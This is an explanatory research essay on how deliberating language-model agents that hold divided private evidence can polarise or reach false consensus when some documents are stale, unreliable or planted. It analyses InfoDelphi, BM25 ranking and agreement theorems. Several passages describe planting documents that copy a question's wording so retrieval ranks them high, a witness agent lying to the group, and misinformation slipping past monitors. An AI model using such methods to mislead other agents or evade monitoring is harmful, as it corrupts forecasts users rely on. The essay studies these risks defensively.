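# Polarisation and confident error when deliberating AI agents hold unreliable private evidence

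## Deliberation when each agent holds different evidence

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to read documents, reason in text and return an answer. Developers often give several agents the same question and let them deliberate, which means that the agents answer, read one another's answers or reasons, and answer again, for one or more rounds. In multi-agent debate, the common form, they share both answers and reasons for a fixed number of rounds. Usually every agent sees the same evidence, so deliberation mainly reweights or revises answers, according to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026). Some newer designs divide the evidence among the agents, in the hope that agents with different documents will make different mistakes and can correct each other. This depends on the documents being sound. If some are outdated, unreliable or planted, the one agent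 that can read them may have difficulty noticing, and the others cannot read them to check.

Suppose three agents must forecast in October whether the chief executive of a manufacturing company will still be in post on 31 December. All three read the public evidence, which consists of the question, its rules and the company's latest quarterly results. Each agent also has private evidence, documents that no other agent can read. The news agent has this autumn's press reports, including one that the board has hired a search firm. The filings agent has this year's regulatory filings, in which a large shareholder demands a change of leadership. The archive agent has only last year's articles, which report rising profits and a new contract for the chief executive.

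In round one, each agent returns a probability that the chief executive stays and a rationale, which is a short written reason for its answer. The news agent answers 0.20, the filings agent 0.30 and the archive agent 0.95. In round two, each agent reads the others' answers and rationales and may revise its own. An aggregation rule then combines the final answers into one; the simplest rule is to average them. If the group had stopped after round one, the average would have been 0.48, which is close to even odds, although no agent had answered near 0.5.

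The archive agent's answer of 0.95 is reasonable given only last year's articles. Confidence in a yes-or-no forecast is measured by its distance from 0.5, so the archive agent is the most confident of the three. The other two agents cannot tell from its answer how old the articles are.

Forecasters often work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.8 has log-odds of about 1.4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose boards hire a search firm in 15% of the years in which the chief executive stays and in 60% of the years in which the chief executive leaves. The likelihood ratio for staying is then one quarter, and its logarithm is about −1.4. An agent that put the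 probability of her staying at 0.8 before it read about the search firm should add −1.4 to 1.4, which gives 0, a probability of 0.5. Two newspapers that rewrite the same agency story count only once, since they are not independent. Once the outcome is known, the Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with the outcome written as 0 or 1, and lower is better. If the chief executive leaves, a forecast of 0.9 that she would stay scores 0.81.

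Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested a case close to this one on 202 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Groups of three models made a forecast, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. When the three models were different and each had its own packet of background information, the second forecast was slightly better on average, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Groups made up of three copies of one model did not improve. These results are limited evidence about deliberation with divided information, because the packets did not measurably improve the forecasts even before discussion, so the models may have had little useful information to share. Schneider and Schramm also did not test deliberately misleading packets.

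### The warning of July 2026

In July 2026, Li, Tao, Zhang and colleagues presented InfoDelphi, a forecasting system that gives its agents a mix of public and private evidence. They recommend dividing evidence this way and report better forecasts with it. In an appendix, under potential risks, they warn that if the private documents are low-quality, adversarial or outdated, "agents may become confidently polarized around incorrect conclusions rather than self-correcting through deliberation". They add that persuasive but flawed rationales could spread errors between agents, and they ask future builders to include evidence verification, estimates of source reliability and safeguards against adversarial persuasion.

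All of this is conjecture, because Li and colleagues did not run experiments in which they planted, aged or degraded an agent's documents. The closest thing to a safeguard in the system they tested is a prompt instruction to prefer high-credibility sources when sources conflict.

Some worked examples later in the appendix are relevant, but Li and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate. In one success, two agents initially gave probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 to the claim that a token sale would attract between $1.8 billion and $2 billion, based on excited coverage. The third agent had the sale page, which showed about $276 million, and after one exchange all three agents were at 0.01. So a group can recover when most of its members start out confidently wrong, provided someone holds a decisive document.

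One of the failures is closer to the warning. The question was whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November 2025, and all three agents held reports of strikes the previous June. They initially put the probability at 0.98, and deliberation raised their estimates to between 0.995 and 0.998. The market resolved No, probably because its rules differed from the agents' reading of the question. If those rules counted only later strikes (the appendix leaves this unclear), the June reports were accurate but out of date. In both this failure and the other, about the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the agents agreed on the wrong answer rather than splitting into confident camps.

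The warning about polarisation can be read in two ways. In the everyday sense, a polarised group has split into opposed camps. On a yes-or-no question both camps cannot be wrong, so the group as a whole cannot have polarised around an incorrect conclusion. In social psychology, "group polarization" means that discussion moves opinions further in the direction the group already favoured, a sense that *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes from the experiments of Moscovici and Zavalloni. In this sense, the warning would describe the Iran case rather well. Li and colleagues do not specify which sense they had in mind, and the phrase about self-correction fits both.

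No later study appears to have tested the warning directly. A direct test would need forecasting agents, private documents made bad on purpose, and a measure of how far apart the agents end up. The nearest later test is *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), in which five agents received partial sightings of an object as it moved, and a key witness lied about its final location in half the runs. A majority of the other four agents settled on the true location in 72.50% of honest runs and in 14.17% of runs with the lie. About half of the failures under deception were majorities for the false location, and the rest were runs with no consensus. The runs with no consensus can't all be counted as polarisation, because in some of them most agents answered that the location was unknown, which shows shared doubt rather than confident disagreement. The experiment is therefore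 good evidence that one bad source can lead agents to agree on an error, but much weaker evidence for the split that the warning seems to describe.

### Outdated, unreliable and adversarial evidence

Bad evidence supports a wrong conclusion because it is outdated, unreliable or adversarial. The text of a document often does not show whether it has any of these problems, or which one. The three differ in the kind of fact that would expose them.

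Outdated evidence was true when it appeared, and agents can recognise it by its date. The archive agent's articles would do little harm if the other agents could see their dates, because the news agent would know that the hiring of a search firm in September is newer evidence than a contract signed the year before. But dates get lost easily. The prompt template for InfoDelphi lists an identifier, a source, a title and some text for each document, and has no field for a date. If the archive agent writes in its rationale that the board recently extended the contract, the other agents cannot tell that "recently" means last year. A date can also be false. In one of the deceptions that Yan and colleagues tried, the witness claimed that a true but old report had arrived after the object's last move. Groups recovered from this more easily than from an invented move or an invented sighting.

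Unreliable evidence comes from a source that is often wrong without meaning to mislead, such as a trade newsletter that prints every boardroom rumour. Its latest article may carry today's date and read just like a reliable one. The only way to tell is to check how often the newsletter's earlier reports of departures came true. An agent that first encounters the newsletter on a single question doesn't have that track record and would have to find it, which current systems seldom try to do. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds that agents which explicitly account for source validity or the decay of evidence in their probabilities remain uncommon.

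Adversarial evidence comes from someone who wants the forecast to be wrong, and who will give the document a fresh date and, if possible, a respectable source. The two tests above therefore fail to catch it, and exposing it generally takes a check outside the group, such as a call to the company or a copy of the filing from the regulator's own site. In some cases, though, the group's combined evidence is enough in principle. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, built medical and disaster-response tasks in which one agent held plausible but false private evidence that the complete set of true facts would refute. Under ordinary collaboration, the group still identified the misleading source only 14.3% of the time, averaged over the models and settings tested.

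An honest agent can bring an adversarial document into a deliberation. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the witness knows the truth and lies. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a case in which every agent follows the rules but some have read a false passage. The archive agent is like these misinformed agents, so a monitor that looks for deceptive behaviour would not flag it.

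### Polarisation and false consensus

Suppose the chief executive leaves in November. The table shows three ways round two might have gone, with invented figures. Each agent's column gives its probability that the chief executive stays, and the last column gives the Brier score of the average probability.

| | News agent | Filings agent | Archive agent | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
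| Round one | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Round two: self-correction | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Round two: polarisation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Round two: false consensus | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Polarisation means that agents end further apart than they began, or firmly on opposite sides, each with high confidence. Disagreement in the first round does not yet count, because agents that start from the same beliefs and then read different evidence should disagree. In the simulations of *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), their final beliefs may also stay scattered unless deliberation gives every agent the same evidence. Disagreement becomes a problem when agents have exchanged their reasons and become more confident without moving closer to agreement.

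False consensus means that all or most agents agree on a wrong answer. In the example, this happens if the archive agent persuades the other two with its rationale about the new contract.

A user who receives only the average will misjudge both outcomes. The polarised group's average is 0.35, which looks like mild doubt even though every agent is nearly certain. The group's Brier score has even improved since round one. The average for the group in false consensus is 0.90, which accurately summarises its members' answers but is a very poor forecast.

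Polarisation and false consensus need different remedies because only polarisation is visible in the individual answers. A system can therefore detect polarisation and respond to it, and the agents may already hold the material that would settle the dispute. The polarised group in the table needs to compare documents and dates. False consensus can't be detected from the answers, since a group that is unanimously wrong looks the same as one that is unanimously right. It can also be very stable. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models researchers who learn from trials of an uncertain option. In that model, false consensus never breaks up, because once everyone has rejected the option, nobody tries it again.

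The agents then need evidence from outside the group. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this on medical questions by giving models that had all agreed on an answer retrieved documents that might contradict it. The models changed their answer in only 14.0 to 26.5% of cases where it was wrong, and in 3.3 to 5.5% of cases where it was correct. When they were told to reconsider without seeing the documents, they changed none of their answers.

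A remedy for polarisation can cause confident error, and vice versa. Pressing a divided group to agree ends the division, but the group may settle on the archive agent's wrong answer. Teaching agents to distrust peers who disagree with them helps a minority keep its view, whether that view is correct or mistaken. In the simulated scientific communities of *Scientific Polarization* (2017), more mistrust of colleagues with different beliefs made polarisation more likely and left more members convinced of the worse theory. Language models may not behave like these idealised researchers, but the two remedies conflict regardless of the simulations' details.

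Self-correction is movement towards the truth, which is easy to confuse with movement towards agreement because a successful deliberation usually shows both. In the table, the news agent and the filings agent move towards the truth even in the polarised group, while the group in false consensus reaches agreement by moving away from it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found premature consensus in 71% of the failed debates it compared and in 20% of the successful ones. Less agreement does not guarantee correction either. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no sightings of their own to the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one fell as well.

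A correct final answer can also hide false facts in a group's shared record. In the tasks of Wan and colleagues, groups rarely identified the misleading source but still answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, often because the question did not involve the false facts. Those facts stayed in the record. When a later task called for a broader clinical plan, 43% of the plans drawn up from such records were inconsistent with those the true facts supported.

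## How evidence is divided among agents, and what the division assumes

How evidence is divided among deliberating agents determines how many of them read a bad document and whether the others can check it. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence by a fixed procedure in InfoDelphi, the system their warning applies to. They also give a mathematical argument for the division and test it on real forecasting questions.

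### The procedure

InfoDelphi starts with up to 30 web documents for each question. Li and colleagues collected these with a search service, removed duplicates, cut each document to 500 characters and set a date limit meant to exclude anything published after the question resolved.

The system ranks the documents with a scoring formula called BM25. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) traces the formula's origins to research of the 1970s and 1980s. BM25 gives a document points for each word of the question that it contains. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents score somewhat lower for their length. The score doesn't depend on word order or meaning. For the question about the chief executive, last year's article "Chief executive to stay in post" would score well, while a report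 that the board has hired a search firm might share few words with the question and so score poorly.

The top half of the ranking becomes public evidence. With 30 documents, all three agents receive the 15 highest-ranked. The system deals out the other 15 in turn, so one agent gets the documents ranked 16th, 19th, 22nd, 25th and 28th, the next gets the 17th, 20th and so on. Each agent ends up with 15 public documents and five private ones. Li and colleagues intend the public documents to help agents understand one another's reasons, and the private ones to add variety.

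The agents then deliberate for two rounds, as in the example of the chief executive. In round one, each agent gives its forecast with a yes-or-no label and a list of the documents it used. In round two, it also sees the group's average. The system combines the second-round probabilities, giving more weight to those further from 0.5.

### The argument from error correlation

Averaging several forecasts cancels their errors only if the errors differ. Three agents who misread the same article in the same way gain nothing from averaging. Li and colleagues argue that dividing the evidence makes the errors less alike, and their Proposition 3.1 calculates by how much. They write the error of agent j as

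error of agent j = ρP + (1 − ρ)Qⱼ

where ρ is the share of documents that are public, P is the error that comes from the public evidence, and Qⱼ is the error that comes from agent j's private evidence. They then make three assumptions:

- The private errors of different agents are uncorrelated.
- Private errors are uncorrelated with the public error.
- Every agent's private error has the same variance.

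Under these assumptions, the correlation between any two agents' errors is

ρ²Var(P) / (ρ²Var(P) + (1 − ρ)²Var(Q)).

If all the evidence is public, ρ and the correlation are both 1, and averaging across agents does not reduce the variance. If half is public and the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. With three agents, the variance of the average is then two thirds of a single agent's variance.

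Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are idealised, since documents retrieved for one question tend to cover the same events. If different agents' private errors have a correlation of c, the value of 0.5 becomes (1 + c)/2, or 0.8 when c is 0.6. When every agent's private documents repeat the same story, as in the Iran case, c is close to 1 and the benefit almost disappears.

The weight ρ is doubtful too. Half of the documents are public, but each agent reads 15 public documents and five private ones, so three quarters of its reading is public. If public and private documents contributed to an agent's error in proportion to their share of its reading, the public weight would be 0.75, and the correlation between agents' errors would be 0.9 with the same equal variances. Averaging three agents would then remove only about 7% of the variance, instead of a third.

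According to a corollary of the proposition, the best share of evidence to make public is between none and all. Li and colleagues reason that less public evidence makes errors more independent but leaves agents less able to learn from one another. Their proof measures this ability by how much can be inferred about one agent's error from another's, which is nothing when the agents share no documents. This measure is odd because an agent that has read a regulatory filing can report its contents to agents with whom it shares no documents. The proof also assumes that communication reduces the group's bias (its average error in one direction), but a persuasive rationale built on a false document would increase it.

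### Bad private evidence and bad public evidence

Proposition 3.1 describes how errors vary together but leaves out bias. Adding a constant to an error changes neither its variance nor its correlation with other errors, so the formula gives 0.5 whether the documents are sound or all misleading. Li and colleagues do not calculate how much error bad evidence would add before discussion, but a short calculation from the same error equation shows this.

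Suppose sound evidence produces no bias, and bad documents shift the private error of k of the J agents by b. Each misled agent's forecast moves by (1 − ρ)b and the others do not move, so a simple average moves by (1 − ρ)kb/J. If the public error shifts by b instead, every forecast moves by ρb, and so does the average. The table gives the results for three agents, a public share of 0.5 and a shift of 0.6.

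| Who reads the bad evidence | Error in each misled forecast | Error in the average | Gap between misled and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, privately | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three agents, privately | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All three agents, publicly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Bad public evidence therefore adds three times as much error to the average forecast as bad evidence in one private set. It also creates no disagreement between the agents that could alert a user, so the likely result is false consensus. Bad evidence held by one agent causes less error at first and produces visible disagreement. If the others persuade the misled agent during discussion, the error disappears, but if the misled agent persuades them, all three forecasts are wrong by 0.3, as they would be if the bad document had been public.

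This comparison assumes that the shift b is the same size in both cases. A single document might shift the private error more than the public error, because it would be one of five private documents but one of 15 public ones. If it shifted the private error three times as much, the harm would be equal in both cases.

Dealing the documents out in turn can also remove the protection. Rewritten versions of one story contain similar words, so they get similar BM25 scores and tend to rank next to each other. InfoDelphi deals neighbouring documents to different agents, so someone who planted three versions of a false report could reach all three agents even if none of the versions became public (the second case in the table).

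Averaging the agents' forecasts dilutes true private documents as well as false ones. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that an average cannot weight public and private information separately, because each forecast contains both. Suppose three agents start from even odds, the public evidence adds 1 to the log-odds, and each agent's private evidence adds another 1. Each agent reaches 2, so the average is also 2, but the combined evidence supports 4. Discussion can restore the missing weight by spreading private evidence to the other agents, but this also gives more weight to bad evidence.

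### How misleading evidence becomes public

BM25 does not test reliability, so nothing in the procedure keeps a planted document out of the public half. Li and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that publishes the exact wording of each question, and anyone can write a page that repeats that wording. If the search service returns that page, BM25 will probably rank it near the top, and all three agents will read it.

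Ranking by meaning has a similar weakness. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test collection of 120 health documents, ten of which make false or misleading medical claims in text written to resemble the test queries. The baseline system ranks by similarity alone, so it cannot mark these documents down. BM25 may cope better with some misleading text because it needs matching words. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), it outperformed retrieval by meaning on a benchmark containing "trap" documents, which resemble the right answer but are factually wrong. However, BM25 offers little protection when an author has copied the question into the document.

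Experiments with people support the idea that shared errors do more harm than separate ones. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) asked 600 participants in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds while seeing one another's estimates. In some groups, the researchers distorted an estimate before storing it, so several members could see the same wrong number. In others, each member saw a separately distorted number. Groups with shared distortions spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value (p = 0.016). GPT agents given the same task became less confident under distortion but did not show this effect, so the human result may not carry over to language models. The experiments also tested random distortions of estimates, not false documents.

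*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested language models more directly. It ran 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of puzzles in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer and only the combined private facts reveal the right one. The shared facts are true, but they act like misleading public evidence. Groups with divided facts answered 30.1% of the puzzles correctly, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7% correctly. Larger groups did worse.

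In *PACE* (2026), which used similar puzzles, debate among agents with divided facts solved 18.2% of them, compared with 10.9% for the best voting arrangement without discussion. But a single pass over the full evidence solved 92.5% and used 777 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), compared with 23,604 for the debate. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of the puzzles.

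Dividing the facts need not reduce accuracy so much if the agents pass them on. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four agents that forwarded their facts reached 95.9% on HiddenBench, slightly more than the 94.2% of a single agent with all the facts and the same computing budget. InfoDelphi forwards rationales instead, so each agent depends on the others to mention the important facts.

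### The forecasting test

Li and colleagues tested InfoDelphi on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket that resolved in September 2025 or later, using three agents running GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. InfoDelphi had a Brier score of 0.178, and its forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5 for 77.9% of questions. Standard debate, in which three agents read all the documents, exchange forecasts and rationales once and average their answers, had a Brier score of 0.202 and was on the correct side for 73.9%. The difference in Brier score was statistically significant across questions (p = 0.021).

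InfoDelphi also combines forecasts differently from standard debate, so not all of this gain comes from dividing the evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced InfoDelphi's confidence weighting with a simple average, it scored 0.196, only 0.006 better than standard debate. When they kept the weighting but made all the evidence public, it scored 0.193, 0.015 worse than the full system. The apparent benefit of dividing the evidence therefore depends heavily on the weighting.

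Li and colleagues also changed other parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of InfoDelphi | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system (two rounds, half public) | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| One round, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Three rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| 30% of documents public | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All documents public | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Random division instead of BM25 | 0.188 | 76.2% |
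| No rationales, only forecasts | 0.211 | 70.4% |

The InfoDelphi paper takes these results as evidence that both divided documents and rationales are essential, but repeat runs weaken the case for division. Over three runs of the full system with GPT-5.4-mini, the mean Brier score was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the published 0.178 is better than the system usually achieves. The all-public version scored 0.193 in the one run reported, only 0.004 worse than the three-run mean. This is compatible with no benefit from dividing the evidence, and also with a benefit as large as the published 0.015. The significance test does not settle the matter, because it compares questions within a run without measuring variation between runs, and because it compares InfoDelphi with standard debate, not with the all-public version.

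The evidence that discussion helps is stronger. When evidence was divided among agents, discussion improved the three-run mean score from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.209 to 0.204 for Llama-4-Scout. But a similar gain appears when all agents have the same documents. The average of five independent GPT-5.4-mini forecasts from the full evidence scored 0.221, compared with 0.202 for standard debate. The comparison is rough because the numbers of agents differ, but it gives little reason to think that discussion only works with divided evidence.

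The paper's worked examples are less clear than they first appear. In one, three agents estimated the probability that buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to a token sale by MegaETH, a cryptocurrency project. An agent that had read about "massive oversubscription" started at 0.86, while the other two cited a total of $1.39 billion and started at 0.12 and 0.03. After one exchange, all three were between 0.08 and 0.11. A single agent with all the documents had answered 0.95. Li and colleagues credit the correction to the private documents that contained the exact total. But the mistaken agent had already quoted the $1.39 billion in its first rationale, as the amount committed "at one point". It seems to have learned from the others how to interpret the number, and agents with identical documents could also have taught it that.

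In another success, all three agents knew that Google had launched its Gemini 3.0 model on 18 November 2025. They first put the probability of its release on 28 November above 0.9, because they misread the date in the question as a deadline. Discussion lowered all three estimates to 0.03, although none of the agents held a private fact that the others needed.

In the MegaETH example, one agent cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had already resolved No. The date limit should have excluded that page. Even without such leaks, a limit set at the resolution date lets in reports of events that happened while the question was open. Some questions may therefore have tested whether agents could find a published answer. Splitting up the documents could help agents find one by giving each agent fewer to search, without helping much when the outcome is still uncertain.

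Even the ordinary documents in this test could mislead. GPT-5.4-mini's score worsened from 0.201 with no documents to 0.216 when one agent read all of them and reasoned step by step. But its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 69.9%, so the documents moved more forecasts to the correct side but probably made the wrong ones more confident.

There is little independent evidence for dividing documents among agents. In Schneider and Schramm's study, the Brier score of three copies of one model went from 0.169 to 0.170 after discussion when their information was divided, and from 0.171 to 0.177 when it was shared. Neither change was statistically significant. Forecasts also changed less predictably with divided information, and Schneider and Schramm estimate that the variance roughly doubles. For groups of different models, the study had only enough questions (202) to reliably detect an effect about two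 and a half times as large as the one observed, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from dividing the evidence.

### Disagreement that remains after discussion

Li and colleagues found that dividing the evidence made agents disagree more, with variance between their forecasts 1.7 times higher than with shared evidence. The agents were equally confident in both settings, with forecasts on average about 0.36 away from 0.5 (for example, 0.86 or 0.14).

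Discussion reduced this variance by 73% when BM25 divided the documents, and by 90% to 92% when all the documents were public. Li and colleagues see the remaining disagreement as protection against herding, in which agents follow the group and neglect their own evidence. They argue that exclusive information "provides an independent basis for conviction that social pressure alone cannot override".

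Their random division complicates this explanation, because it also gave each agent exclusive documents, yet discussion still removed 90% to 92% of the variance. Private evidence alone is therefore not enough to keep agents disagreeing, and which documents are private must matter. It is also unclear whether the extra disagreement improved the forecasts, since random division scored 0.188, about the same as the three-run mean for BM25.

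Variance measures how far apart the agents are, regardless of who is right. If the news agent and the filings agent finish at 0.05 and the archive agent at 0.95, the variance is 0.18 whether the chief executive leaves or stays. The archive agent has held on to a mistake if she leaves, but has kept the group from unanimous error if she stays.

Each agent can read its own documents in full but sees only short rationales from the others, so it has reason to trust its own evidence more. In the first token sale described earlier, this helped the one agent that had the sale page to hold out against two confident peers. An agent with a convincing forgery would have the same reason to hold out. To tell whether the remaining disagreement is useful, researchers would need to count how often the agents that hold out are right, both with sound documents and with bad ones, but Li and colleagues do not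 report this.

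## How bad evidence produces confident disagreement

Two agents can reason correctly from different documents and reach confident, opposite conclusions. If one set of documents is bad, one of the agents will be confidently wrong. An agent that still disagrees after discussion is therefore not necessarily stubborn or careless. Economists have worked out conditions under which discussion must lead such agents to agree, but deliberating language models meet those conditions only in part.

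### Three stale articles

Suppose the archive agent starts from even odds on whether the chief executive will stay, and reads three of last year's articles. Each is four times as probable if she stays as if she leaves. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence, so its odds that she stays become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 0.985. The news agent also starts from even odds, but reads three reports that are each four times as probable if she leaves. Its odds that she stays become 1 to 64, a probability of 0.015.

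Both agents have done the arithmetic correctly, but the archive agent wrongly assumes that last year's articles are still fully relevant to this December and that each one adds information the others lack. If the articles are undated, it has little reason to question either assumption.

A more careful agent would allow for the chance that an article is uninformative, meaning that it is equally likely to favour staying whether she will stay or leave. Suppose an informative article favours staying with probability 0.8 if she will stay and 0.2 if she will leave, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4, while an uninformative one favours staying half the time either way. The table shows how much different levels of doubt reduce the archive agent's confidence.

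| How the archive agent treats its articles | Probability of three favourable articles if she stays | The same if she leaves | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All informative and independent | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 0.985 |
| Each has its own 50% chance of being uninformative | 0.275 | 0.043 | 6.4 | 0.865 |
| The whole batch has one 50% chance of being uninformative | 0.3185 | 0.0665 | 4.8 | 0.827 |
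| All three repeat one informative story | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |

When the doubts are separate, each article favours staying with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 if she stays and (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 if she leaves. Cubing these gives the probabilities that all three articles favour staying, 0.275 and 0.043. When one doubt covers the whole batch, the agent cubes before averaging, which gives (0.8³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.3185 if she stays and (0.2³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.0665 if she leaves. When the articles repeat one story, the second and third add nothing and the ratio stays at 4.

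A shared doubt reduces confidence more than separate doubts because it raises the chance that all three articles are uninformative. Before the agent reads them, that chance is one in two with a shared doubt and one in eight with separate doubts. The shared doubt fits the archive agent better because all its articles come from the same archive and year.

Even 0.827 is probably too high for stale articles. The calculation assumes that uninformative articles point in random directions, so it treats agreement among three articles as evidence that the batch is reliable, and the agent's trust in the batch rises from 50% to about 68%. But old articles tend to agree because they describe the same past. If a stale batch would always be unanimous, and equally likely to point either way, the archive agent's probability should be 0.67. If the agent also knows that last year went well, so that any stale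 article would be favourable to the chief executive, it should be 0.60.

None of these doubts lowers the archive agent's credence below 0.5. Doubt about whether an article is informative moves its likelihood ratio towards 1. The ratio falls below 1 only if the agent suspects that the article is more likely to appear when the claim it supports is false, for instance because someone planted it. So an agent with only stale articles can become less confident, but it needs other evidence to change sides.

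The news agent has that evidence. Suppose the two agents show each other all six articles. If both trust every article fully, the ratios cancel (64 × 1/64 = 1) and both agents move to 0.5. But if each trusts its own articles fully and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's whole batch is uninformative, the archive agent divides its odds of 64 to 1 by 4.8 instead of 64. That leaves odds of about 13 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. By the same calculation, the news agent finishes at 0.07. They still disagree strongly after reading the same six articles because each doubts the three that the other supplied.

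New public evidence can then drive the agents further apart. Suppose an article praises the chief executive. The archive agent trusts it, gives it a ratio of 4, and moves from 0.93 to 0.98. The news agent suspects that the company placed the article because she is about to leave, gives it a ratio of one half, and moves from 0.07 to 0.04. Both responses are reasonable given what each agent believes about the source. *Scientific Polarization* cites several theoretical models of this effect, in which the same evidence moves rational people in opposite directions.

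### What the agreement theorems require

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out confident disagreement. Aumann proved that if two agents start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have quite different private evidence. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

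To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between the two agents. M leaves open several possibilities for what the archive agent has read. Under each of them, the agent must give the claim a probability of 0.93, because otherwise its probability would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the claim given M is the average over these possibilities, so it is also 0.93. The same argument applied to the news agent shows that the prior probability given M is 0.07. If both agents have the same prior, these two values must be equal, so the agents cannot be at 0.93 and 0.07.

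Aumann's theorem describes agents whose probabilities are already common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how agents could reach that state by talking. The agents take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises its own after hearing the other's. Every informative announcement rules out some of the evidence the speaker might have held. If there are finitely many possibilities, the process must end after finitely many rounds, when the probabilities are common knowledge and therefore equal.

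The archive agent and the news agent would agree after one exchange, without showing each other any documents, if they shared a prior that treated every article as sound. Suppose both know that each has read three articles, and that every article has a ratio of either 4 or one quarter. When the archive agent announces 0.985, the news agent can infer that all three of its articles were favourable, since no other combination gives that number. The news agent combines this with its own evidence and announces 0.5. The archive agent can then infer what the news agent read, and it also moves to 0.5.

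Neither theorem guarantees that the agents will agree on the truth. In this example, the news agent's reports alone supported a probability of 0.015, but trust in stale articles raised its estimate to 0.5. If the news agent had held one report instead of three, the combined odds would have been 64/4, or 16 to 1, and both agents would have settled on 0.94. The theorems permit this false consensus because they require the agents to share a prior but don't require that prior to be accurate.

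Agents can also agree without using all they know. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin in private and then forecast the probability that the coins match. Each says 0.5 whatever its own coin shows, so neither learns anything about the other's coin from the forecast. They agree immediately and stay at 0.5, although their two observations together would show whether the coins match.

Deliberating language models may fail to meet the theorems' conditions in at least two ways. First, they may not share a common prior, which has to cover the reliability of every source as well as the claim itself. Copies of one model probably come closer to sharing one than different models do, because they learned about newspapers and archives from the same training data. Second, an agent may be unable to tell from a peer's rationale which newspaper the peer has read, in which case a shared opinion about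 that newspaper doesn't help.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also require the exchange to be complete. Agents don't have to share documents, but each announcement has to carry precise information about the evidence behind it, and the announcements have to continue until they reveal nothing new. An agent that reads "0.95" from a language model can't work out which documents produced it, because the same model might have answered 0.90 on another run. A fixed limit of two rounds, as in InfoDelphi, may also stop the exchange too early.

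### Distrust between agents who disagree

When an agent cannot check a peer's sources, a natural shortcut is to trust peers whose conclusions resemble its own. In *Scientific Polarization*, Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall model a community in which everyone does this.

The agents repeatedly choose between two options. They know that option A succeeds half the time and that option B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better, but they don't know this. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. In each round, agents who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The rest use A, which teaches them nothing new. All agents then see all the results, reported honestly and without error.

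Without distrust, each agent would apply Bayes' rule to every result. O'Connor and Weatherall instead use a rule for uncertain evidence, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new belief = P(H|E) × t + P(H|not E) × (1 − t)

H is the claim that B is better, and E is the result that another agent reports. P(H|E) is the belief the listener would reach if it were certain of the result, and P(H|not E) is the belief it would reach if it were certain that the result had not occurred. The weight t is the listener's confidence that the report is true, which depends on how far apart the two agents' beliefs are:

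t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two beliefs, m is the strength of mistrust, and P(E) is how probable the result seemed to the listener beforehand. If the agents hold the same belief, d is 0 and t is 1, so the listener accepts the report completely. Once d × m reaches 1, t equals P(E) and the report leaves the listener's belief unchanged. With m = 2, agents ignore anyone whose belief differs from their own by 0.5 or more.

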